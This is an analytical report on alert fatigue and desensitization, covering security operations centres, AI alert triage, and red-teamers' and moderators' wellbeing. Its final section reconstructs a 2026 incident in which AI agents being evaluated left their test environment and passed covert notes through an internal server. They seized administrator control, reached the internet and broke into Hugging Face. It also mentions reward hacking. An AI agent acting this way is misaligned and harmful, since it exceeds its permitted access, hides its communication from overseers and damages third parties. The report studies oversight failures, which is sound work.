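In 2013, hackers breached the American retailer Target and installed malware that stole 40 million customer card numbers, according to Bloomberg. Drawing on Bloomberg's account, Alahmadi and colleagues say that the malware was far from sophisticated and that Target had the means to detect it. Some months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye.

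Target's detection system detected the malware and raised a high-risk alert. The company's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

Only part of the case fits alert fatigue, although people often cite it as an example. The Bangalore analysts picked out the right alert and passed it on. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alert. That is plausible, but the team could also have been overloaded, or have read the alert and misjudged it. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts Minneapolis received at the time, how many of them were true, and whether anyone opened this one. Hindsight also makes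 the crucial alert easy to pick out.

The disabled function is better evidence of distrust, because someone had to decide to turn it off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most SOCs avoid automatic responses because false alerts are so common and an automatic response to one could disrupt the business. At a retailer, deleting a legitimate file from the payment system might stop sales. False alerts may therefore have weakened Target's defences before the attack began, by leading its staff to turn off the only response that did not require someone in Minneapolis to act.

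People can also dismiss a correct alert without having seen many false ones. In 2023, attackers hid malicious code in phone software made by 3CX. Security products flagged the software, but users and 3CX itself took the detections for false alarms. This was a reasonable first guess, since a familiar program from a known company is a typical harmless cause of alerts. An attack through a trusted supplier exploits that reasoning. Habituation is an unlikely explanation, because few users would have seen this detection often enough to get used to it. Analysts who are good at recognising harmless events could be especially easy to fool in this way.

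### How many alerts go unread

Security companies often publish surveys in which SOC staff say how many alerts they ignore. In *Anton's Alert Fatigue*, Chuvakin collected many of these figures and called much of the data conflicting and useless. One survey found that SOC teams received an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignored 62% of them. Axur, a security company, cites a 2020 report by the research firm Forrester in which teams received 11,000 alerts a day and never addressed 28% of them. It also cites a 2021 survey by another research firm, IDC, in which analysts ignored between 23% and 30%.

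Taken at face value, the first survey implies that a team dealt with about 1,456 alerts a day, and the Forrester report implies about 7,920. At ten minutes per alert, a team would need 30 analysts working a full eight-hour day to investigate the smaller number and 165 to investigate the larger. Most SOCs have far fewer. In the Oxford survey, 14 of the 18 participants who gave the size of their SOC said it had fewer than 20 analysts. So when people in these surveys say their team dealt with an alert, they usually can't mean that an analyst investigated it. Software may have closed it, or an analyst may have glanced at the title.

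"Ignored" is just as vague. It could refer to an alert that nobody saw, one that an analyst left because others were more urgent, or one that she correctly recognised as harmless. Staff also have to estimate how many alerts they did not look at, which is hard to remember. Some of the companies that pay for these surveys sell products marketed as reducing alerts. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* reports on a survey from Vectra, which sells threat detection tools, in which hundreds of security professionals blamed false alerts for burnout and missed threats. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many SOC staff feel overwhelmed, but they can't show how often anyone misses an attack or why.

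Ndichu and colleagues propose a more precise definition. They would say that an SOC has alert fatigue when any of three numbers exceeds a limit that suits the site:

- the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious
- the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift

The first number can rise just because more alerts arrive. The second rises when analysts become more suspicious, which is close to the opposite of fatigue. Only the third measures a change in the analyst, but accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are so rare. Suppose an analyst reads every alert carefully at the start of her shift but closes them all without reading them by the end. If 1 alert in 10,000 is real, she will be right on 99.99% of the alerts she doesn't read. Her accuracy may even go up, because she no longer mistakes harmless alerts for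 attacks.

A better test would compare the share of real attacks that analysts catch early in a shift with the share they catch late in it. Too few real attacks occur for this, so the SOC would have to add alerts from simulated attacks to the queue without telling the analysts which they were.

### Tuning rules and grouping alerts

The most direct remedy is to change the rules that produce useless alerts. In the SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues studied, staff regularly reviewed old alerts and adjusted the rules behind them. One manager went through past tickets with customers to find out which alerts they didn't want. Better communication can also prevent some alerts from taking up staff time. One analyst described a flood of unusual network messages that the SOC had to investigate and that even the networking team at the next desk couldn't explain. The cause was a new security tool that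 nobody had told them about.

A badly written exception can be dangerous because an attacker may find it. Suppose an SOC ignores everything from a machine that scans the network for weaknesses, since its activity always looks like an attack. An intruder who takes over that machine can then search the network without raising an alert. It would be safer to except only the usual scans at the usual times. An SOC has to assume that someone will look for such gaps deliberately, whereas a hospital that silences an alarm by rule will sometimes miss an emergency by chance.

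Grouping related alerts may be more promising, because it can reduce the number of decisions without discarding evidence. One attack can set off alerts for a suspicious email, then an unusual login, then a large transfer of data. Each may look unimportant by itself, and different analysts may close them on different days. Seeing the alerts together can also help analysts recognise the attack.

DeepCASE, a system that van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, groups alerts by the sequence of events that preceded them. A neural network learns which of those events matter most, then the system clusters alerts with similar histories so that an analyst can judge each cluster as a whole. Ndichu and colleagues report that this reduced analysts' workload by 90.53%, so 1,000 alerts would become about 95 decisions. The system underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. But the analyst's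 mistakes can also do more harm, since one wrong judgement can dismiss every alert in a cluster. DeepCASE also has little data to work from when an SOC first installs it, and an attacker could in theory add misleading events to change how it groups an alert.

Giving analysts a clearer procedure also helps, and it doesn't require changing the alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite several studies, including fieldwork in a working SOC, in which an explicit structure for investigations made analysts more consistent and improved their results.

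Rotating analysts between alert triage and other work should help if they miss attacks because of habituation, or because a long run of harmless alerts leads them to stop searching too soon. It should do little about discounting, since an analyst who returns to the same unreliable tool after a month has no new reason to trust it. Moving analysts between customers could also make them worse at judging alerts, because they rely on knowing what is normal on a network, which takes time to learn. Moving them between tasks for the same customer would avoid most of that loss.

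### What researchers have tested with AI triage

AI systems can filter alerts before analysts see them, rank the ones that remain, link related ones, or help an analyst investigate. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of such systems and classified each by how realistic its test was:

| Purpose of the system | Real SOC data or use in an SOC | Public test datasets or detailed simulation | Limited or artificial tests | Total |
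|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alerts | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Ranking alerts | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Linking related alerts | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Assistance from language models | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 9 | 65 | 13 | 87 |

Only nine studies, about one in ten, are in the most realistic group. Members of the review team had co-written four of those, but colleagues who had not worked on these studies did the grading. One of the nine measured the alerts in an SOC without testing a remedy. As with the software that filters hospital alarms, a good result on stored data doesn't show that people would respond better to the alerts that remain.

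The test datasets are often a poor substitute for real alerts. About two thirds of the filtering studies used one of two well-known collections of network traffic, which contain records of connections instead of the alerts an SOC would receive. Their labels usually record whether something was an attack, but not what an analyst decided about it. Microsoft has released a much more realistic dataset, with 1.6 million alerts from more than 6,000 organisations. It includes the analysts' decisions, but not how long they took or what they checked.

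Some results from real SOC data are impressive. In one organisation, a filter by Ban and colleagues caught 99.6% of the highly critical alerts and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of the others. If it detected attacks equally well in the SOC where 1 alert in 10,000 was real, about ten of every eleven alerts it passed on would be real, and analysts would have little reason to discount them. But Ndichu and colleagues warn that models trained in one SOC consistently perform worse in another, and only one of the 87 studies tested its system in more than one environment. A later system from Ban's group reduced false positives by 53%. In the SOC where 1 alert in 10,000 was real, a cut of that size would still leave about 4,700 false alerts for each real one.

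Two of the nine studies examined people working with a language model. In one, Microsoft ran a randomized trial of its Security Copilot assistant with 149 novice analysts. Those with the assistant were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, the participants knew whether they had the assistant, and the study was not peer reviewed. Novices may also benefit more than experienced analysts, who already know how to read most alerts.

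In the other study, 45 analysts at one SOC had access to the language model GPT-4 for ten months and sent it 3,090 queries. That is about seven per analyst per month, so most can't have used it for every alert. They mostly asked it to explain or write computer commands and to edit text. The study gives a realistic picture of what analysts wanted from the model at the time, but it didn't measure whether they made better decisions. Models are much better now, so analysts might trust a newer one with more of the work.

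Ndichu and colleagues also sorted the 87 studies using a scheme shared with Tariq and colleagues' 2025 survey of alert fatigue. In 55 studies, the system worked by itself. In 25, it gave the analyst more information and left the decision to her. Only seven involved collaboration, in which the system and the analyst adapted to each other. How much an analyst can usefully contribute depends on whether she understands the system's reasons. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers published between 2017 and 2023 and found that 88% relied on methods that can't explain their output. Analysts already discount alerts from tools that give no reasons, and they may treat an unexplained AI ranking the same way. Or they may trust it too much and stop checking the alerts it ranks lowest.

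Many filters learn from analysts' past decisions, so they can hide alerts that people were wrong to dismiss. Prescribing software that learns from doctors' overrides carries the same risk. If Target had trained such a filter on its Minneapolis team's decisions, the training data could have included the alert about the card-stealing malware as an example to ignore.

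## Red-teamers exposed to disturbing model outputs

Red-teamers play the attacker, whereas security analysts wait for one. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) divides the job into three steps. The red-teamer poses as someone who would misuse the model, such as a harasser or a terrorist. She invents a way to get past the model's safeguards. Then she reads the reply and judges how much harm it could do. She may first have to study how a hate group talks so that she can write like one of its members. At other times she plays a harmless user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice. She also has to record how she got each harmful reply before she starts again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes two red-teamers who describe spending "hours and hours" on this.

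Nurses and security analysts find that most alerts need no action, and may learn to discount later ones. False alarms explain little about a red-teamer's job, because she is trying to get harmful replies, and when she sees one, the model has in fact produced it. They may matter more to staff who review alerts from systems that monitor models. A red-teamer could still habituate to a kind of output or become numb to it. She also decides what to write down, so a finding she dismisses may leave no record, whereas an ignored alarm usually stays in a log.

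Software increasingly writes the attacks, but people still have to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) notes that people who review automated red-teaming see much the same material as those who write prompts by hand. Reviewers in that study read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. Pendse and colleagues expect automation to leave people with the most unusual and disturbing cases, because these appear least often in the automated tools' training data.

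### The case for protecting red-teamers

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers have unmet mental health needs, and that employers should treat these as a matter of workplace safety. They call the work "interactional labor" because the harmful content comes out of a conversation in which the red-teamer takes part. A content moderator, who decides whether posts break a platform's rules, sees what other people have made. A red-teamer helps to make it, and may feel responsible for it. For each part of the job, Pendse and colleagues look for a profession that does something similar and borrow its protections:

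| Part of the job | Similar profession | Harm seen in that profession | Protection proposed for red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | Taking a character's thoughts for their own | A routine for leaving the role, and talks with colleagues about how it felt |
| Imagining who could get hurt | Mental health professionals | Compassion fatigue, a loss of feeling for others caused by the work | A varied mix of projects |
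| Recording the output | Conflict photographers | Trauma from going over what they saw | Personal limits on exposure, and a colleague who watches for signs of distress |
| Repeating the process | Content moderators | Persistent distress and intrusive thoughts | Peer support, less vivid ways of viewing material, and news of what their findings changed |

They also propose a professional organisation across companies, modelled on the American actors' union, that could bargain for time to recover and help contractors get health insurance.

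Most of this argument rests on analogy. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and some of their comparisons are distant. They cite research in which American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Red-teamers, however, know they are not hurting anyone. The most relevant experiment they cite is a virtual version of Milgram's obedience study, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed signs of stress although they knew the learner did not exist. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots that red-teamers test do. The experiment makes it plausible that red-teaming is stressful, but it does not show that the stress leads to lasting illness.

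There is a little direct evidence from red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues draw on press accounts and on a study by Zhang's group, which interviewed red-teamers and other people who handle harmful AI content. Red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own moral code. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. If that pattern is common, the usual problem among skilled red-teamers is distress rather than desensitization.

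By contrast, people who had red-teamed Anthropic's early models said in wellbeing questionnaires from the company that they felt positive about the task. According to Gillespie and colleagues, these were several hundred untrained crowdworkers whom Anthropic had told to make its chatbot behave badly. Crowdworkers can usually stop a task they dislike, while an employee may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. The people who agree to an interview about distressing work may also be those it has distressed most. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither shows how common distress is among full-time red-teamers.

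Gillespie and colleagues say plainly that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Theirs is an essay about who does the work and whose values guide it, and it warns that AI companies could repeat the mistakes of social media companies, which hid moderation from public view and were slow to protect the people who did it. Red-teaming is already moving from salaried staff to outside contractors, often overseas, who have less job security. Confidentiality agreements can keep workers from talking about their conditions. Even an offer of help can mislead, as when the organisers of a public red-teaming event took the fact that nobody had used the on-call therapists as a sign that the event was safe. (Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both this essay and *When Testing AI Tests Us*, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent groups.)

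### Distress among content moderators

Researchers have measured distress much more carefully in content moderators than in red-teamers. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. It also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labelled data or gave technical support. Trained interviewers assessed the Seattle participants as well. The table shows the share of each group with each problem.

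| Problem | International moderators | Seattle moderators | Seattle comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | no interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

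Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for probable PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The questionnaire figure therefore probably overstates the rate of PTSD among moderators several times over. The interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as far more severe than the comparison group's, but they scored symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which seems to have left almost the whole comparison group at zero. Even the moderators averaged under 5 points on an 80-point scale. The interviewers also found current mood disorders, such as depression, much more often in the moderators than in the comparison group. The groups were so small that a few more or fewer cases would change the comparison substantially.

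*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of the moderators at a single international company, about 80% of whom took part. This avoided a weakness of earlier anonymous surveys, in which nobody knew who had answered. Of the 160 moderators who answered, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. An earlier anonymous survey by the same research group had found 34.6%, perhaps because distressed moderators were more likely to answer it, although the two groups of moderators also differed in age, sex and location.

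The two studies had different results on whether more exposure does more harm. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored almost five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between how many hours a day their international moderators spent on such content and how severe their PTSD or depression was. They concluded that the workplace and a person's ways of coping matter as well as the amount of exposure.

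Both studies have flaws that could explain why their results disagree. Spence and DeMarco counted how often moderators saw content they found distressing. A moderator who has become numb would report little exposure however much she saw, and one who is already unwell would report a lot, so some link between exposure and distress was almost guaranteed. Gauthier and colleagues asked about hours of potentially distressing work, which is a better measure. But they also adjusted for how much moderators' intrusive memories of the work upset them. If long hours harm moderators by giving them such memories, that adjustment would hide much of the harm.

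### Numbness and its opposite

High distress doesn't rule out numbness, since some people may suffer while others stop reacting. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that softens hate speech before moderators read it, notes that repeated exposure can dull or heighten people's emotional reactions. The study did not directly measure either effect.

Cook (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, found signs that moderators become more sensitive with experience. She had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented social media posts, and tested whether pleasant material would relieve their stress. The pleasant material helped little, and the longer people had worked as moderators, the more negative their experience was. If the job normally numbed people, the veterans should have been the least bothered. The result is more striking because people who can't bear the work tend to leave, which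 should make the remaining veterans look calmer.

By contrast, law enforcement staff who examine distressing images said in interviews for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* that the images upset them at first but that the distress faded as they saw more of them. One investigator felt physically sick in the early days but after a few weeks could happily eat sandwiches while working. After that, only new kinds of material provoked a strong reaction.

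This looks like habituation, much as computer users notice a security warning again when its appearance changes. But the interviews relied on people's memories of their own reactions, which nobody had measured on the first day. The two groups also did different work, since Cook's moderators read text and had to decide what was acceptable, while the investigators looked at images and could hope to catch someone. Red-teamers read text, as the moderators did, but they also keep looking for failures that nobody has seen before, so if they go numb, it may be mostly to the familiar ones.

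A team can look desensitized when the members who are most uncomfortable leave, even if no individual has changed. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people who red-team AI systems in China. One woman described a team where mostly men had checked AI-generated pornography. Those who found it uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and managers gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. On such a team, experienced staff might be calmer than new staff simply because the others had left.

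### Feeling less and judging less severely

A red-teamer's emotional response to an output is separate from how dangerous she rates it and whether she reports it. An investigator who no longer reacts to disturbing images may still classify them as accurately as ever. A red-teamer who still has nightmares may have begun to call outputs minor that she would once have called serious, because she has seen so much worse. Only changes in rating or reporting make the model less safe, though feeling less may matter a great deal to the red-teamer herself.

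Numbness is most likely to affect judgement when people judge by their feelings. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, says that for some questions testers have to ask themselves whether an output makes them uncomfortable, and that only people can assess the full range of ways users might react. Gillespie and colleagues recall that moderators in the early days of social media worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". A tester who follows such a rule and no longer feels bad will let more through. The danger is smaller if she has to answer a factual question, such as whether the reply contains working instructions for a weapon. A team could therefore expect numbness to distort its ratings of cruelty or manipulation more than its ratings of technical danger.

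Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, offer a rare test of whether exposure changes such ratings. In 2019, they showed each of 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented posts, ranging from mild prejudice to calls for murder. Participants rated how hateful and offensive each post was and chose what the platform should do about it. They rated the later posts less hateful and less offensive than the first, as one would expect if even brief exposure desensitizes people, but were more likely to want the later posts deleted.

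So participants became stricter in their decisions even as they rated the posts less severe. Someone who had seen only the ratings would have concluded that they were becoming more lenient. In terms of signal detection theory, their threshold for acting fell by more than the perceived severity of the posts did.

The study can't show what years of exposure do to a professional, because participants read only eight posts, which takes a few minutes, and had no training or quota. The drop in ratings after the first post may also be a contrast effect rather than desensitization. People have nothing to compare the first post with, but an insult looks mild once they have read that a group of people should be killed. Red-teamers could be prone to the same effect, since they collect the worst outputs they can find. An output that would alarm most users might seem ordinary next to yesterday's. Their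 ratings would then fall even if they were as upset as ever, and counselling would not correct the ratings.

Researchers have measured only the first of the two changes in red-teamers, and only in part. Zhang's group used interviews and Anthropic used questionnaires to record how people felt, but neither appears to have followed the same people long enough to see their feelings fade. Apparently nobody has published a test of whether red-teamers rate the same output as less dangerous, or report it less often, after months on the job.

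Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A team could keep a set of old outputs with agreed ratings and slip a few into each red-teamer's work every month, while asking separately how much the work upsets her. Suppose she scores outputs from 1 to 10 and reports anything above 6. If a year later she scores every output one point lower, she will report fewer of them, but she still ranks them correctly, so the team can lower the cut-off to 5. If she instead gives nearly everything a 5, she has lost sensitivity and no cut-off will separate the serious outputs from the rest, so the team needs someone else to check her ratings.

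### Professional composure

Some desensitization may also be healthy. Pendse and colleagues cite research that describes it as an adaptive response that develops naturally as moderators gain experience. One approach to protecting moderators aims to balance desensitization with normal feeling, so that they keep an emotional distance at work but still react to distressing events in their own lives. On this view, the investigator who can eat lunch at his desk has learned to do his job, and an employer who tried to restore his original reaction would harm him.

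Composure may help judgement as well. A red-teamer who is badly upset may stop reading a long reply before she reaches the detail that makes it dangerous. She may also avoid the subjects that disturb her most, so the team never learns how the model handles them. Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that persistent, uncontrollable stress makes people less creative, and a creative red-teamer finds more faults. But they leave it to future research to test whether better mental health improves red-teaming.

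However, not everyone who seems calm has adapted, because avoidance can look like composure. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who relied on avoidance, such as drinking or giving up on coping, had more severe PTSD and depression. Two of the law enforcement staff also felt uneasy about how little the material now affected them, and wondered whether it had changed their sense of right and wrong. Their unease is a reason to check their judgement, but it isn't evidence that their judgement has worsened. A calm red-teamer's ratings are a better guide than their mood to whether they still recognise serious outputs.

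### Findings that managers don't want

A red-teamer can feel strongly about an output, rate it correctly and still not get anyone to act on it. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, 15 of them in the formal study, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Eleven said testing began only after the product was built. A serious finding at that stage means rework and delay, so managers have a reason not to want one.

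Several participants described pressure to go easy on the "blue team", the staff who defend the system and fix its faults. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the red-teamers should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. In that project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and one participant said staff had to look after their own mental health.

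Other organisations narrowed what counted as a finding. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A harmful reply that contained none of the terms might not have counted, even if it alarmed him. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant one.

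These accounts come from a small group of people, mostly young men, in one country, and Ren and colleagues did not check them against the companies' records. They still suggest an explanation for weak reporting other than desensitization. Red-teamers who learn that severe findings annoy their managers may report fewer of them or describe them more mildly. Their reports would then look like those of desensitized people, but rest and counselling would not improve them. A company would instead have to start testing earlier and let someone other than the product's managers decide what happens to the findings.

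In one case, red-teamers testing weather prediction software did not hold back. They paused the sensors that fed the AI system and got it to produce invented weather disasters. Managers at first thought the fake disasters might make good social media promotion, but as the attacks went on, they became furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

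## Signals OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, but staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, and each time testing continued or soon restarted. This could be because staff had grown used to bad behaviour by models, or because they did not understand what they were seeing, had no authority to stop a test or were in a hurry.

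### What staff saw between May and July

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, and it denied many of them internet access. They could still fetch software from an internal server, and on 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, so the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorized internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told.

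On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks which services other computers on a network offer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

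Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. An alert the next day led responders to investigate again, and this time they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board.

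Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another security alert, about unusual account activity, led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own incident, so the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July.

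Press reports have simplified this sequence. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but the people in charge of security may not have. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The staff on duty on 27 June saw theirs and decided to carry on, which is a different mistake from missing them.

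OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, says "should have", which admits a mistake.

### Six explanations and what they predict

OpenAI says almost nothing about what its employees were thinking. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that the technical report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture.

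METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to investigate at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, so they had no mandate to examine why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated these terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data, and that almost every transcript they read was from 7 July or later.

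Nobody outside OpenAI knows the state of mind of the people who made these decisions. But their actions can still count for or against an explanation, because the main candidates lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Desensitization to routine cheating | The same people respond less each time they see models break the rules |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Staff describe what they see correctly but don't realise how serious it is |
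| Information held by separate teams | People handling a later signal don't know about the earlier ones |
| Missing monitors | Nobody notices the agents until they disturb something else |
| No clear rule for stopping | Staff find a problem, but testing continues because nobody has to stop it |
| Pressure of schedule | People who know the risk go ahead and give lack of time as the reason |

More than one of these could be true, and one could cause another. For example, a company in a hurry may never install a monitor.

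### Why the evaluation continued on 27 June

OpenAI researchers had many chances to get used to models cheating. Models often find an unintended way to score well on a task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI says this is a common problem in training and evaluations, and that all current frontier models do it. In most cases the model finds the answer on a public website or in the history of a piece of software. OpenAI sometimes wants an agent to take a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating.

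More serious rule-breaking had also happened before. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents had escaped from their test environments. Someone who had seen many such cases end harmlessly could easily have assumed the events of 27 June were another harmless case.

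That would be learned discounting as much as desensitization, since it depends on a belief about how often cheating leads to harm. The people on duty also may not have had this experience, because those who see models cheat every day are mostly the researchers who train and test them, and the on-call staff were answering an alert from a cybersecurity tool. The researchers' exposure couldn't have desensitized the on-call staff. The staff could have picked up the researchers' attitude, as the resident in San Francisco picked up her colleagues' when they told her to ignore the alerts, but OpenAI reports nothing of this kind.

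The responders on 27 June do not seem to have become habituated to alerts. They opened the alert, investigated it and correctly identified the cause, as the analysts in Bangalore did before the Target breach. Their decision looks more like how security analysts treat "benign triggers", which are correct alerts about legitimate activity. Agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what they could do. A port sweep would rarely be a reason to stop a hacking test.

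Besides the port sweep, the responders had found a shared message board and a route into the rest of the network. According to Wijk and colleagues, the task instructions told each agent to attack its target using only one particular flaw. They called for neither the message board nor the route. Perhaps the harmless explanation for the sweep made everything else seem part of the test too.

It may also have ended the investigation too soon. Agents had taken administrator-level control of the server the evening before, and staff apparently didn't learn this until 5 July. People searching for rare targets tend to stop early, and a responder who has already found a plausible cause has even less reason to continue. Short staffing could have had the same effect. There may have been few colleagues to consult, because 27 June was a Saturday and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. OpenAI doesn't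 say how many people were on duty.

Of the figures OpenAI has not published, the most useful would be the number of similar alerts these responders had handled before. Discounting would be a strong explanation if the tool had flagged hacking tests 200 times that spring and every case had been harmless. But if this was the first such alert, neither discounting nor desensitization to such alerts could explain much.

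Staff responded more strongly to each successive signal. OpenAI records no action after the sighting in May. In June, staff investigated but let the evaluation run. On 5 July they took the server offline, and on 20 July they shut the evaluation down. In the first hours of that day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. If staff had been growing desensitized, their responses should have weakened. But the signals also became more serious, and different people may have handled them, so the trend is only weak evidence against desensitization. Staff may also have been desensitized before May, in which case their response, like that of the New York clinicians, could hardly have weakened further.

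The on-call staff may have lacked clear authority to stop the test. OpenAI says they "advised", which suggests that someone else made the decision. After the break-in, OpenAI promised to make clear who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and began to build a tool for halting evaluations across the company. It also adopted rules that require responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. These changes may not mean that the old rules were unclear, since companies often write stricter rules after an accident whether or not the old ones caused it, and OpenAI already had a plan for responding to safety incidents. Still, an evaluation keeps running until someone stops it, so unclear rules make it more likely to continue.

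Even a rested and attentive person might have let it run, depending on how she weighed the consequences. If stopping delayed OpenAI's research by two days, about the length of the interruption in July, and a break-in delayed it by a month, then stopping would reduce the expected delay only if it had more than about one chance in 15 of preventing a break-in. A responder who thought she was seeing an ordinary hacking test could honestly have put the chance lower. The harm to Hugging Face was a further reason to stop, but OpenAI's staff would not have suffered that harm.

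Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. In early July, OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations, rebuilt the server and removed the agents' credentials. But agents were on the internet again within about a day of the restart. A pause in June would probably have helped only if someone had used it to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out of their tests.

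### What the leaders did not know on 5 July

At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by 5 July. One team noticed it in late May, and responders identified it on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response were not aware of the board or its significance. This is what one would expect if separate teams held the information. Desensitization does not easily explain it, because the leaders could not have become used to a board they did not know about.

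Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which reports on a presentation by OpenAI executives in early August, states that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down in early July. OpenAI's blog post three weeks later conflicts with this account, describing the loss of the messages as a side effect of rebuilding the server.

Both accounts could be true if the engineers who did the work knew about the board and their leaders didn't. But if the leaders set out to close the board, they knew that agents had been communicating without permission and still restarted the evaluations within two days. Misjudgement or haste would then explain more of what happened, and the separation between teams less.

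The repairs suggest that staff saw the problem mainly as a software flaw. They blocked the weaknesses they knew of and reported one to the server software's maker. That is the normal response when an intruder exploits a flaw, and it can work well if the intruder has no other way in. It works less well when the agents remain in the test with the same tasks and can look for another flaw. OpenAI later found that the model behind most of the break-in had been in training while the first message board and internet access were available, so rebuilding the server could not undo what the model had learned there.

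Staff in May and June described the agents' behaviour correctly but apparently did not see what it meant, which fits the idea that the behaviour was unfamiliar. OpenAI says that it didn't fit neatly into the company's existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams. For example, a security engineer might have understood the software flaw without knowing that models can learn to repeat a trick that has earned them a reward, while a training researcher who knew this might never have heard about the administrator accounts.

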